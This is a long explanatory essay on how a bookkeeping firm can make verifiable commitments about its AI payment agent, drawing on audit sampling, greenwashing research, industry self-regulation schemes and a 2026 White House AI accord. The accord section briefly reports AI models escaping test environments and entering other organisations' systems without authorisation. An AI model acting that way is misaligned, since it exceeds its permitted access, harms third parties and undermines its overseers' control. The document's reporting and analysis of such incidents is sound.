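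One proposed test assigns an agent's autonomy level by how much human help it needs to complete tasks. The tester first gives it tasks with nobody available to help. If it succeeds often enough, it counts as Level 5, where a person only observes. If not, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals and refusals, as a Level 4 user would, and becomes more involved in each further round until the agent succeeds.

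This could mislead a bookkeeping client, because needing help is different from asking permission. An agent that pays every invoice without asking, and gets many of them wrong, would fail the first round. It might then receive a lower autonomy level than a competent agent, although nothing stops it from acting alone. A better test of a limit like the firm's would be to give the agent a 740-dollar invoice, withhold approval, and see whether any money moves.

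Tuan and Sanyal propose a "Trust Certificate" that would rate a specific version of an agent as approved, conditional or rejected. The rating would rest on simulated tests of whether the agent follows regulations, handles business figures correctly, and resists attempts to trick it into exceeding its permissions. They generated 1,800 test scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and healthcare and compared them with 125 regulatory requirements. Their method covered 48.3 percent of the requirements, against 33.1 percent for the usual method of inventing different kinds of customer, but it did not reliably beat simply asking a language model to write the tests. Because an agent could pass every scenario with more than half the requirements untested, a client should ask which requirements the tests covered.

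Both certificates would cover the agent but not the clerk, who could still approve payments without reading the invoices. The issuer would also test the agent before the firm connected it to the firm's email, bank accounts and payment settings. So a client would still need somebody to examine real payments.

Customers may not notice whether a good audit backs a certification label. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a label increased their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when more was at stake. The survey measured trust in the label, not the quality of the audit behind it, so a label with a weak audit might well increase sales just as much.

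### How many payments to examine

A checker who examines real payments doesn't need to look at very many. If a share *p* of payments breach the limit and the checker examines *n* of them, chosen at random, then:

chance of finding at least one breach = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 2 percent of payments breach the limit, a checker who samples 50 at random has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one breach (1 − 0.98^50).

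| Payments that breach the limit | 50 examined | 150 examined | 500 examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% | 39% |

A clean sample of 150 is therefore good evidence that breaches are rarer than one in fifty, but poor evidence that there were none. Sampling is much better at finding repeated breaches than isolated ones. To catch the isolated ones, software can compare every payment with the approval log, and the checker can use the sample to check what software can't, such as whether the invoice was genuine and the account number matched.

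The figures are also correct only if the checker recognises every breach in the sample. A checker who misses half of them has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one among 150 payments, rather than 95 percent.

Above all, the figures hold only if the checker samples from records that include the breaches. Suppose the firm made 1,000 payments above 500 dollars last year, and 20 of them went out without approval. If the firm hands over its log of 980 approvals, the checker could examine every one and find nothing wrong. The checker should instead draw the sample from the clients' bank statements, which the firm cannot edit, and ask for the record of approval for each payment. The firm should have hours, not weeks, to produce these records, since with more time it could fabricate the missing ones. It would be safer still if the system sent the client or the checker a copy of each approval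 as soon as the clerk gave it.

A firm that had dropped approvals altogether would fail on the first payment a checker picked from a bank statement. But if the checker reports such failures only one time in ten, the firm's chance of exposure is 10 percent, below the 15 percent needed to make cheating unprofitable in the earlier example. A larger sample would not help, because exposure here depends on the checker's willingness to report.

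### Hiring a checker who can afford to report a breach

When the bookkeeping firm buys a check, it can make each of the following choices to suit itself or to make the result worth more to its clients.

| Choice | Convenient for the firm | More convincing to clients |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker | The firm | Clients draw one of three qualified candidates by lot |
| When the fee is due | After the firm has read the report | In advance, to an escrow agent who pays a flat fee on delivery |
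| Where the sample comes from | The firm's approval log | The clients' bank statements |
| Who does the work each year | The same person | A new person, perhaps from the same company |
| Who checks the checker | Nobody | A second checker, who repeats 20 percent of the sample without warning |
| Who gets the report | The firm, which may publish it | The firm and its clients on the same day |

If a checker needs ten minutes per payment and costs 80 dollars an hour, checking a sample of 150 takes 25 hours and costs 2,000 dollars. Back-checking 30 of those payments adds 400 dollars. A firm that can't afford all of this should probably start by letting its clients select the checker, drawing the sample from bank statements and sending out the report directly, because these three steps cost almost nothing. The evidence from Gujarat doesn't show how much they would achieve without the back-checks.

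Changing the checker every year also has a drawback, because a newcomer has to learn how the firm's payments work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better where such learning takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. Keeping the same auditing company but changing the individual auditor is a reasonable compromise, since the factory study found fewer reported violations when an individual auditor returned.

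Clients can often recognise a captive checker, one whose income depends on pleasing the firm, without seeing any payments. One sign is a fee too low for the work. A checker who offers to examine 150 payments for 300 dollars would earn 12 dollars an hour for doing the whole job, and is more likely to be skipping most of them, as auditors in Gujarat apparently did. Another sign is that the checker does other business with the firm. Short and colleagues cite earlier research that found auditors more lenient when they could make a lot of money selling the same client other services. If the checker also sells the bookkeeping firm its payment software, a bad report could cost the checker far more than the 2,000-dollar fee.

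Results can look suspicious even when all of them are passes. In the quarterly test with planted invoices, where the pass mark is nine out of ten, a careful clerk will often catch all ten and occasionally only eight. No clerk has more than a 39 percent chance of catching exactly nine in any one quarter, so eight straight quarters of exactly nine would happen by luck at most about once in 2,000 times. Such a run would look much like the Gujarat readings that clustered just below the legal limit.

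A client can also ask how many firms the checker has ever failed. If one firm in ten had something wrong, an honest and competent checker would have about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 in a row.

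## Reporting results so that silence is noticed

An honest checker does little for clients if the firm decides which findings they see. A check of the bookkeeping firm might find an approval for every payment to a new payee, but none for 20 payments above 500 dollars. The firm could then truthfully announce that a person approves every payment to a new payee, without mentioning the other 20 payments.

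*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) treats this selective disclosure as the core of greenwashing. A company publishes good news about its environmental or social performance and withholds the bad. Every statement it makes can be true, so a client should look for what the company has left out as well as for false statements.

### Why half the truth pays

In Lyon and Maxwell's economic model, a company has two activities, and each turns out well or badly. The company may not know the results when it reports. It can publish or withhold a result, but can't invent one. An activist sometimes investigates companies that publish a single good result, and punishes any that hid a bad one.

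The two halves of the bookkeeping firm's promise, on large payments and on new payees, can represent the two activities. Suppose a good result on either half is worth $10,000 in extra business and a bad one is worth nothing. Clients think there is an 80 percent chance that each half turned out well and a 50 percent chance that the firm checked it. The firm knows it has one good result and one bad one.

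If a firm publishes both results, it gains 10,000 dollars. If it publishes only the good one, clients suspect that it may be hiding something, but they also know that it may never have checked the other half. On average they value such a firm at about 16,700 dollars, so publishing only the good result pays even though the clients aren't naive.

An expected penalty of 10,000 dollars makes the half-truth unprofitable, but it doesn't make the firm candid. Clients value a firm that publishes nothing at about 12,700 dollars, since it may simply not have checked, and that is still better than 10,000. Lyon and Maxwell warn that the threat of exposure can make companies "clam up" in this way. With a penalty this large, a company with mixed results publishes both only if

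*r* < 1 / (2 − *θ*)

where *r* is the chance that each result is good and *θ* is the chance that the company knows it. At *θ* = 0.5 the cut-off is 67 percent, so a firm with an 80 percent chance of good results stays silent. At *θ* = 0.9 the cut-off is 91 percent and the same firm publishes everything, because silence is now worth only 5,700 dollars. Once clients are sure that a firm has the figures, they can assume that it is withholding them for a reason.

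The bookkeeping firm's software can log every approval, so the firm could hardly claim ignorance. But under the model, a firm also has a reason not to keep a log, because good records make its silence look worse. Lyon and Maxwell cite research finding that many American companies avoided the ISO 14001 standard partly to limit public access to their internal information. The firm should therefore promise both to approve the payments and to keep the log.

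### A registry that let companies choose

From 1995, American companies could report their cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to a public registry run by the Department of Energy. According to the Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006), the department kept the rules flexible to attract as many participants as possible, and 417 organisations reported over the first decade. A company could report on its whole business or on a single project. It could also choose its baseline, the level from which it measured a cut. The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) explains that the baseline could be the company's emissions in any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical figure.

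Electric utilities also had to tell a federal regulator how much fuel they burned, on forms that a company officer and an outside accountant certified. No utility could yet capture its carbon economically, so the fuel figures gave a good estimate of emissions. In *Strategic environmental disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2011) compared these estimates with the reductions utilities reported to the registry. Utilities in the registry, taken together, reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas those that stayed out cut their emissions. In an early version of the study, 323 of the 550 reports examined coincided with an actual increase in emissions.

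This doesn't mean that joining made utilities dirtier. The participants were mostly large companies with growing demand, and Kim and Lyon found that joining had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity. A utility might have cut emissions at one plant while burning more coal at another, and the registry allowed it to report only the cut.

The bookkeeping firm could do the same by reporting only on its best month or the clients with the tidiest books. It could also change its baseline by raising its limit from 500 dollars to 5,000. The count of unapproved payments might then fall from 20 to 2, and the firm could advertise a 90 percent improvement without checking any more invoices.

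Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, followed 54 participating utilities from 1995 to 2003 and found that many overstated their cuts but many understated them. They measured the gap between reported and actual cuts as a share of the reported cut, so a utility that reported 100,000 tons and achieved 40,000 would score 0.6, while one that achieved 150,000 would score −0.5. Growing utilities tended to overstate, perhaps because they needed regulators' goodwill to expand. Utilities in deregulated markets tended to understate, especially when profits were low, perhaps because shareholders dislike spending on the environment. Growth and low profits had less effect where outsiders watched more closely. A bookkeeping firm with impatient investors might likewise understate the hours its clerks spend on approvals, so a client shouldn't assume that errors in the firm's reports always make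 it look better.

### Which companies leave out what matters

A company can publish many figures and still omit the important ones. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured this for 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They took the share of relevant pollutants and resources that a company disclosed and subtracted the share of its environmental damage that those items caused. In their example, a railway discloses 22 of 27 pollutants, or 81 percent, but these cause only 51 percent of its damage. The gap of 0.30 shows that the railway left out some of its most damaging pollutants.

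Companies that did more damage were less selective in what they disclosed. The pattern was stronger in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties, although the number of groups made no clear difference on its own. This fits Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which a company that everyone already suspects has less to lose by publishing a bad result. A trusted firm's reports therefore deserve as careful a reading as a notorious firm's.

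The damage figures were estimates, based largely on each company's revenue in each industry, and a correlation can't show that scrutiny caused the difference. The measure also gives a company that discloses nothing a score of zero, the same as one that discloses everything. Leaving out the companies that disclosed nothing hardly changed the results, but any score that counts only what companies publish can have the same flaw.

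Figures on response times, staff training and software uptime would be harmless for the bookkeeping firm to publish. But a client needs to know how many payments went out without approval, and eight other figures don't make up for leaving that one out.

### Finnair's disappearing targets

In 2017 the Finnish airline Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17 percent from 2013 levels. When 2020 came, Finnair did not mention the target in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*. It had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

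Those didn't last either. Biobased Diesel's *Finnair redefines its climate commitments, pushes back net-zero target date* reports that in October 2024, fourteen months before the first was due, Finnair replaced it with a 34.5 percent cut in intensity by 2033. Finnair also moved its long-term goal to 2050.

| Target | Due | Measured from | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 17% lower intensity | 2020 | 2013 | Absent from the 2020 financial statements |
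| Net emissions halved | 2025 | 2019 | Replaced in 2024 |
| 34.5% lower intensity | 2033 | 2023 | In force |

Finnair's stated reasons were its finances after the pandemic, the closure of Russian airspace, and its old neutrality goal's heavy reliance on offsets, which means paying for cuts elsewhere. The new intermediate target allows no offsets, so it may be better, but it amounts to a cut of only about 13 percent in total emissions. The airline announced the 2024 change openly, which is much better than dropping a target without saying so. But each target has a different baseline, and two measure intensity while the other measures net emissions, so a passenger can't compare them to see how Finnair has done since 2013.

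The bookkeeping firm could do the same by announcing in November 2027 that an outside auditor will examine every payment from 2029, and then never publishing its results for 2027. The new promise might even be stricter than the old one. To prevent this, the firm can promise from the start that replacing a promise never cancels a report already due, and that it will publish results under the old and new rules side by side for a year.

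### Three ships and a policy

Lyon and Maxwell take another example from a 2003 list of greenwashers. The cruise line Royal Caribbean cited its advanced wastewater treatment as evidence of environmental progress, but had installed it on only three of its 26 ships, all of which sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. Shein is a newer example of a company making a true statement that sounds broader than it is. According to the NewClimate Institute, a climate research group, Shein has committed to using only renewable energy in its own operations, but 95 percent of its emissions come from its value chain, which the commitment doesn't cover.

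"A person approves every large payment our agent makes" could be just as narrow if a subcontractor's agent makes most of the large payments. Three ships can sound like progress when a report leaves out the other 23, so a client can test a claim like this by asking for the total number of large payments, including the subcontractor's.

Companies sometimes publish a policy and do little or nothing to carry it out. In the 1990s, American utilities joined a government programme called Climate Challenge, which aimed to bring their carbon dioxide emissions below 1990 levels by 2000. Power plant emissions instead rose 20.3 percent between 1990 and 1999, according to the campaign group NRDC. That figure covers the whole industry and doesn't show what any single utility did, but Michigan Ross, a business school, describes an evaluation that found no overall difference between utilities that joined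 and those that did not. Similarly, the bookkeeping firm could publish a page on human oversight and never switch on the approval step. Readers could detect this only from figures on actual payments.

### A quarterly report that has to add up

The bookkeeping firm could publish the following report on the 15th of the month after each quarter, always on the same page and with the same lines, and leave the old reports up. The figures are invented.

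| Line | April to June 2027 | What a reader could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | 500-dollar limit, unchanged since 1 January | A quiet change to the limit |
| All payments software made for clients | 9,420 | Payments the firm has moved outside the limit |
| Payments needing approval | 1,312 (9 waiting on 1 April, 1,303 new) | How much the promise covers |
| Approved and paid | 1,268 | Whether the other lines add up |
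| Rejected | 31 | Whether approvers ever refuse |
| Still waiting on 30 June | 11 | Payments parked until after the report |
| Paid without approval | 2 | Breaches |
| Exceptions used | None; the limit allows none | An unwritten exception |
| Planted invoices caught | 9 of 10 | Approvers who click without reading |
| Changes to software or settings | 1, a supplier's update on 11 May | Why breaches happened |
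| Corrections to earlier reports | None | Errors found later |
| Signed by | The owner, by name | Who answers for the figures |

Below the table, the firm describes each breach. The update on 11 May switched off the approval step for repeat invoices. The next day the agent paid 640 dollars to one supplier and 1,150 dollars to another before the firm noticed that its bank records and approval log did not match. Both clients owed the money, but the payments were still breaches. The firm restored the setting, told the clients within two days and paid each 500 dollars.

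The counts for the four outcomes must add up to the number of payments needing approval: 1,268 + 31 + 11 + 2 = 1,312. If the firm leaves out the two breaches, the total falls two short. If it hides them among the payments still waiting, the next report has to start with 13 waiting payments instead of 11 and account for them. If it raises the limit, the number needing approval drops while the total number of payments stays about the same.

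Counts are better than percentages here. If 100 of the 1,270 large or new payments that went out had lacked approval, the failure rate would be almost 8 percent. But the firm could divide by all 9,420 payments instead and report that nearly 99 percent complied with its policy.

A determined cheat could also delete the two breaches from the total. The public would not notice, but a client might if each client also received a list of its own approved payments to compare with its bank statement. If one client in ten made the comparison, the chance that at least one breach would come to light would be 19 percent for two hidden breaches at different shops and 88 percent for 20 (1 − 0.9^20). A checker is still necessary, but the lists cost almost nothing to provide.

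The firm should publish the report even when nothing has happened. Somebody can disprove "Paid without approval: 0", whereas a missing report could mean anything. Publishing every time also leads readers to expect the next report. If the October report doesn't appear by the 15th, clients can see that something is wrong, and the contract can count a report more than five working days late as a breach.

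The first report should include an extra column for the last quarter before the promise began. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to make clear whether they have changed anything. If 300 large payments went out unread in the quarter before the promise, clients can see what the promise achieved. If none did, the firm has put an existing habit in writing, which is still useful to a client who wants the habit to last.

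### When the honest firm gets the blame

If a firm publishes this report, its competitors can advertise themselves by pointing to the firm's two unapproved payments and truthfully saying that they have never reported any.

Environmental campaigners have often rewarded silence in this way. Lyon and Maxwell contrast the oil company BP, which talked about its efforts on global warming and won a mock award for greenwashing in 2002, with Exxon, which was loudly sceptical about climate change and attracted less attention from activists. *Green hush campaigns against sustainable businesses cause them to go silent*, from the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability, describes a study by Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis of 18 years of data on companies in a well-known sustainability index. Companies facing boycotts or protests became less likely to publicise their place in the index. The chip company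 AMD stopped mentioning it for two years after an environmental group sued over its planned campus in Texas. This suggests that companies under attack say less even when they have good news, though keeping quiet about good news is different from hiding a failure.

Companies that stop reporting on their targets can also stay anonymous after researchers have found them. The press covered few of the companies that admitted missing their 2020 emissions targets, and it could not easily cover those whose targets disappeared. Shirley Lu, one of the researchers who counted the disappearances, told Columbia News Service that the researchers' agreement with CDP, which supplied the data, prevents them from naming the companies.

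The best remedy is probably a public list that makes silent firms as visible as candid ones. A trade journalist or a group of clients could keep it, recording each firm with autonomy limits, the date its report is due, and the result. "No report" would appear in the same column as "two breaches", so a competitor that had never reported anything would no longer seem to have a clean record. Keeping the list takes only a few hours a quarter, but there may be nobody who wants to do it for small bookkeeping firms.

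A client can do much of this alone by asking every firm it considers for the same table. It should also ask how each firm looks for breaches, because two breaches found within a day are a better sign than none from a firm that never compares its payments with its approvals. The smaller penalty for self-reported mistakes also helps, as long as clients don't leave over the first honest report.

Kim and Lyon, by contrast, concluded from the registry that only mandatory reporting under consistent rules would solve the problem. They may well be right about large polluters, but no such rule seems likely for a firm of 25 people. The nearest substitute is a reporting duty in the firm's client contracts.

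### What the firm can reasonably keep back

Some details would hurt people if the firm published them. Clients don't want competitors to know whom they buy from or what they pay. A thief could exploit knowing which setting failed in May, when the approvers are on holiday or what the planted invoices look like. The greenhouse gas registry faced a similar problem. Its founding law, which GovInfo reproduces, protected trade secrets and confidential commercial information but still required companies to certify that their figures were accurate.

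Wang and colleagues argue that AI companies can probably disclose some more information, even about the security of model weights, without harming their security, finances or reputation. For example, a company could state that it has a programme for detecting insider threats without explaining how the programme works.

The bookkeeping firm can give different readers different amounts of detail. The public gets the counts and a short description of each breach, without names. Each client gets every detail of its own payments, and the checker sees everything. If even the number of payments would reveal too much about the firm's size, the firm can give that number only to clients, though outsiders then can't tell whether two breaches are many or few.

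Secrecy about a weakness should also have an end date. In May the firm could immediately tell the two affected clients what had happened, but wait to describe the faulty setting publicly until its supplier had fixed it for everyone. If that took until September, the firm would still count both breaches in its July report and add, "We are withholding one technical detail until 30 September, because other firms may still be exposed." Readers would then know what was missing and when to ask for it.

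## Limiting alone or joining a scheme

The bookkeeping firm could arrange its checks, refunds and quarterly reports on its own. It could also join other firms in a scheme with common rules and put the scheme's badge on its website. Clients might find the badge more reassuring than one firm's promise, since no member can loosen the common rules by itself. A member could escape the rules by leaving, but it would have to take down the badge, and a client might notice.

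The drawback is that the badge looks the same on every member's website, so a client can't tell from it which members actually read their invoices.

### A reputation that members share

Researchers often call a scheme like this a club, because its members bear costs in return for a benefit that non-members don't get, in this case a good reputation. Companies in one industry often share a reputation, as American chemical companies learned in the 1980s. After several well-publicised disasters, above all an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that, in industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.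 A company with clean plants could do little about this alone. In October 1989 the industry's association created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

When firms share a reputation, each can leave the work of maintaining it to the others. Suppose twenty bookkeeping firms share a badge, and clients know roughly how many members keep the limit but not which ones. If all twenty keep it, the badge brings each firm 38,000 dollars a year in extra profit, the value of a believed promise in the earlier example. That profit falls in proportion to the number of members that stop. Keeping the limit costs each firm 30,000 dollars a year in approvals.

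| Members keeping the limit | Value of the badge to each member | Result for a member that keeps the limit | Result for a member that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38,000 | 8,000 gain | |
| 19 | 36,100 | 6,100 gain | 36,100 gain |
| 16 | 30,400 | 400 gain | 30,400 gain |
| 15 | 28,500 | 1,500 loss | 28,500 gain |

The first firm to stop keeping the limit saves 30,000 dollars and loses only 1,900, because the other nineteen firms bear most of the damage. A firm that had promised alone would lose the whole 38,000 if its clients found out. The badge therefore weakens each firm's reason to keep the limit, unless somebody finds the members that have stopped and expels them. Once five have stopped, the honest members would be better off without the badge.

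King and Lenox describe two ways a club can fail. Companies with something to hide may join to conceal it, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also do less than they promised, which is called moral hazard. Membership can even serve as insurance, since a company sued after an accident can argue that it was following accepted practice. A bookkeeping firm that had paid a forged invoice could make the same argument to an angry client.

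Some scholars think that clubs can work without formal penalties. A chief executive whose company lags behind may be embarrassed in front of the others, and members may gradually come to see the rules as normal. Members can also learn from each other. A bookkeeping firm that found a good way to catch split invoices could show nineteen others how, at almost no cost to itself. Responsible Care relied heavily on this kind of influence, and its association held thousands of meetings and forums a year.

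### A scheme that never expelled anyone

Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution target that companies had to meet. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and left the amount to each company, which could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the form. The association's stated policy was to remove any company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote their 2000 study. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competitors can't just agree on harsher penalties, because antitrust law often restricts how they may punish one another.

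King and Lenox tested the scheme with a public register in which American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally release, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that amount. They adjusted for size because the members were mostly large companies, which would have looked dirty on total emissions alone.

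Members of Responsible Care polluted more than their size and business would suggest. They were also larger and better known, as one would expect of companies with a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members after the scheme began. Non-members sped up their improvement after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the companies that had stayed out.

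The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but not that it slowed them down. King and Lenox also ran an analysis that removed lasting differences between companies, and the gap it found between members and non-members was too uncertain to rule out chance. That analysis relied on companies that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 firms to 160.

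### Members that were different before they joined

Companies choose whether to join, so members and non-members may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the scheme. Suppose struggling plants join to get help. They would have cut their pollution by 2 percent a year on their own, and the scheme raises this to 3 percent, while healthier plants outside it manage 5 percent. Members' cuts are then two percentage points smaller than non-members', even though the scheme increased them by one point. Conversely, if the companies that join were about to clean up anyway, a useless scheme will look effective.

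Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to get around this by using the fact that a company usually enrolls all its plants at once. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant may become a member for reasons unrelated to local conditions. They used such outside influences on membership to estimate how joining affected a plant's pollution.

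Their final estimate, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so joining set a typical plant back nearly four years.

This method also has a weakness, because it assumes Dow learned nothing in New Jersey that it could use in Louisiana. The size of the effect is uncertain too. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found that members' pollution per employee was on average no lower than that of similar non-members, but not that it was clearly higher. Neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution, nor did King and Lenox. All these data come from before 2002, when the scheme did not yet require outside certification.

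Joining a scheme to reduce pollution could lead a company to pollute more. One possible reason is that membership reduces outside pressure on the company. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research suggesting that members of such schemes may face fewer inspections and boycotts. Something similar could easily happen in bookkeeping, where a client who used to read the firm's quarterly report might stop once the firm had a badge.

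### What other programmes add

Responsible Care is only one scheme, and an unusually lax one. Darnall and Sides (2008) combined nine studies covering more than 30,000 firms in several American programmes, including the 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals and one for ski resorts. According to EPOnline's *Study*, firms outside the programmes performed 7.7 percent better than participants overall, and 24 percent better than participants that monitored themselves.

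These figures don't prove that joining a programme harms the environment, because combining nine studies doesn't remove the selection problem from any of them. The programmes also differed in more than who did the monitoring. The larger gap for self-monitored programmes still fits the club argument, since a company that grades itself can take the credit without doing the work. Darnall suggested another reason, that companies outside a programme may set themselves harder goals than the programme does. This favours the bookkeeping firm's own limit, because a rule that twenty competitors can all accept will probably be looser than one a careful firm would write for itself.

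A much larger analysis supports the idea that a programme's rules matter. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and compared the programmes by the quality of their governance, meaning how rigorous their internal rules and procedures were. Programmes with better governance did more to improve their members' environmental and financial performance. A client assessing a badge may therefore do better to ask how rigorous that programme's rules are than whether voluntary programmes work in general.

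Strict programmes may also attract companies that were already better. This would be a serious problem for a government deciding whether to promote such programmes, since it needs to know whether they change how companies behave. It matters much less to a client shop, which only wants to find a firm that keeps its limit, whether the scheme improved the firm or merely selected it.

However, a lax scheme can attract the wrong firms. Suppose that 60 of 100 bookkeeping firms would keep a limit and 40 would not, and that a scheme without inspections attracts 30 of the first group and, because membership makes them look trustworthy, 30 of the second. Only 50 percent of members would then keep the limit, compared with 75 percent of the 40 firms outside. A client would do better to choose a firm outside the scheme. If the scheme starts inspecting its members and expels 20 of the 30 cheats, the figures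 become 75 percent for members and 50 percent for everyone else.

### Why a regulator in the background helps

The American nuclear industry had a scheme that seems to have worked. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, assessed the industry's plants. Twice it passed its assessment to the government's nuclear regulator, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents and calls the regulator a "gorilla in the closet".

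The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so the regulator may not deserve all the credit. King and Lenox hypothesize that a club may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge each member and who gain nothing from sparing or punishing it. Such an outsider doesn't have to be a government. American film studios, for example, leave film ratings to an independent board.

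Short and Toffel, who also worked on the study of factory audits, reported in 2010 that companies were more likely to keep promises to regulate themselves when regulators were watching closely. Companies were also more likely to keep promises they had made when under no explicit threat, perhaps because a company that promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away. Companies with poor records of obeying the law were less likely to keep their promises, although their customers most need promises they can rely on.

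The second finding suggests that it is worth checking when the bookkeeping firm adopted a limit. A limit it adopted in a quiet year probably deserves more trust than one it adopted a week after a client threatened to sue.

### A long list of members is persuasive

The number of companies that join a scheme seems to impress people more than what the companies have to do. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how strongly they supported a strict law, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary effort by companies and asked again.

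The effort could be strict, with 70 percent recycled content in plastic containers, or modest, with 30 percent, and either all the companies in the industry joined or only half did. Malhotra (2019) describes simulations that were run on the answers to estimate how often supporters of the strict law would win.

| Voluntary effort | How often supporters of the law prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
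| All companies join, strict rules | 4% |
| All companies join, modest rules | 16% |
| Half the companies join, strict rules | Only slightly less than 68% |

If all the companies are the same size and those that stay out use no recycled plastic, a modest rule for everyone produces 30 percent recycled content across the industry, while a strict rule for half the companies produces 35 percent. The strict rule does slightly more for the environment, yet much less to weaken demands for a law.

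The experiments measured support for regulation, not whether people believed that the companies would keep their word, so they don't show that having more members makes a promise more credible. It is also sensible to care about the number of members, since a voluntary rule can only replace a law if most of the industry follows it. Even so, Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective, and suggests that outside bodies should check what companies do and tell the public. A client comparing two badges should probably read the rules before looking at the number of members.

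### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the accord's title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The six companies are about as broad a group as the American AI industry could offer.

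The accord sets out four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company first needs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers.

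This improves on the White House promises of 2023, which nobody was assigned to monitor. But each company has its own auditor, and no single body checks all six. The reported terms don't prevent a company from choosing and paying its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. The auditor reports to the company's directors, so customers may never learn what it found unless the company tells them.

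A company that breaks the accord also faces no announced penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the FTC, the agency most likely to pursue a company for a false promise.

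The accord hardly limits autonomy. Its closest provision says that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. There was good reason to include this clause, because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. But the clause doesn't require a person to approve anything, so an agent that paid every invoice by itself would comply if the company had intended it to do so. A breach is also hard for outsiders to establish, because only the company knows for certain what it intended.

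It is harder to judge how much an outsider should trust the six to keep the accord. Their small number is one reason for trust. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value the common benefit enough to contribute more than their share. Each company also has a strong interest in the industry's reputation, since a hack by one company's model leads to calls to regulate them all. The nuclear institute also had few members, but it had a regulator to turn to, and its members competed less.

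Short and Toffel's findings give reasons both to doubt the accord and to trust it. The accord creates no new legal requirements, so it doesn't lead regulators to watch the companies more closely, and three of the six companies had recently lost control of models during tests. But the companies faced little immediate threat of a federal law, since Trump opposed one and Congress could not agree. On that count, their promise deserves a little more trust than one made to stop a bill that was about to pass.

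The accord may also become stronger. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Responsible Care also added outside certification, although this took more than a decade.

The accord's text is at least public. Earlier, in August 2026, the White House had met major AI companies about a separate voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy because the government kept the rules private. Such a scheme may be useful to the government and participating companies, but it gives customers almost no basis for judging a company's limits.

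### A scheme for twenty bookkeeping firms

The White House accord is no use to a firm of 25 people, because it covers companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. If the bookkeeping firm's supplier has signed it, the firm could truthfully advertise that its agent runs on a model from a company in the accord, but clients still wouldn't know whether an employee sees their invoices.

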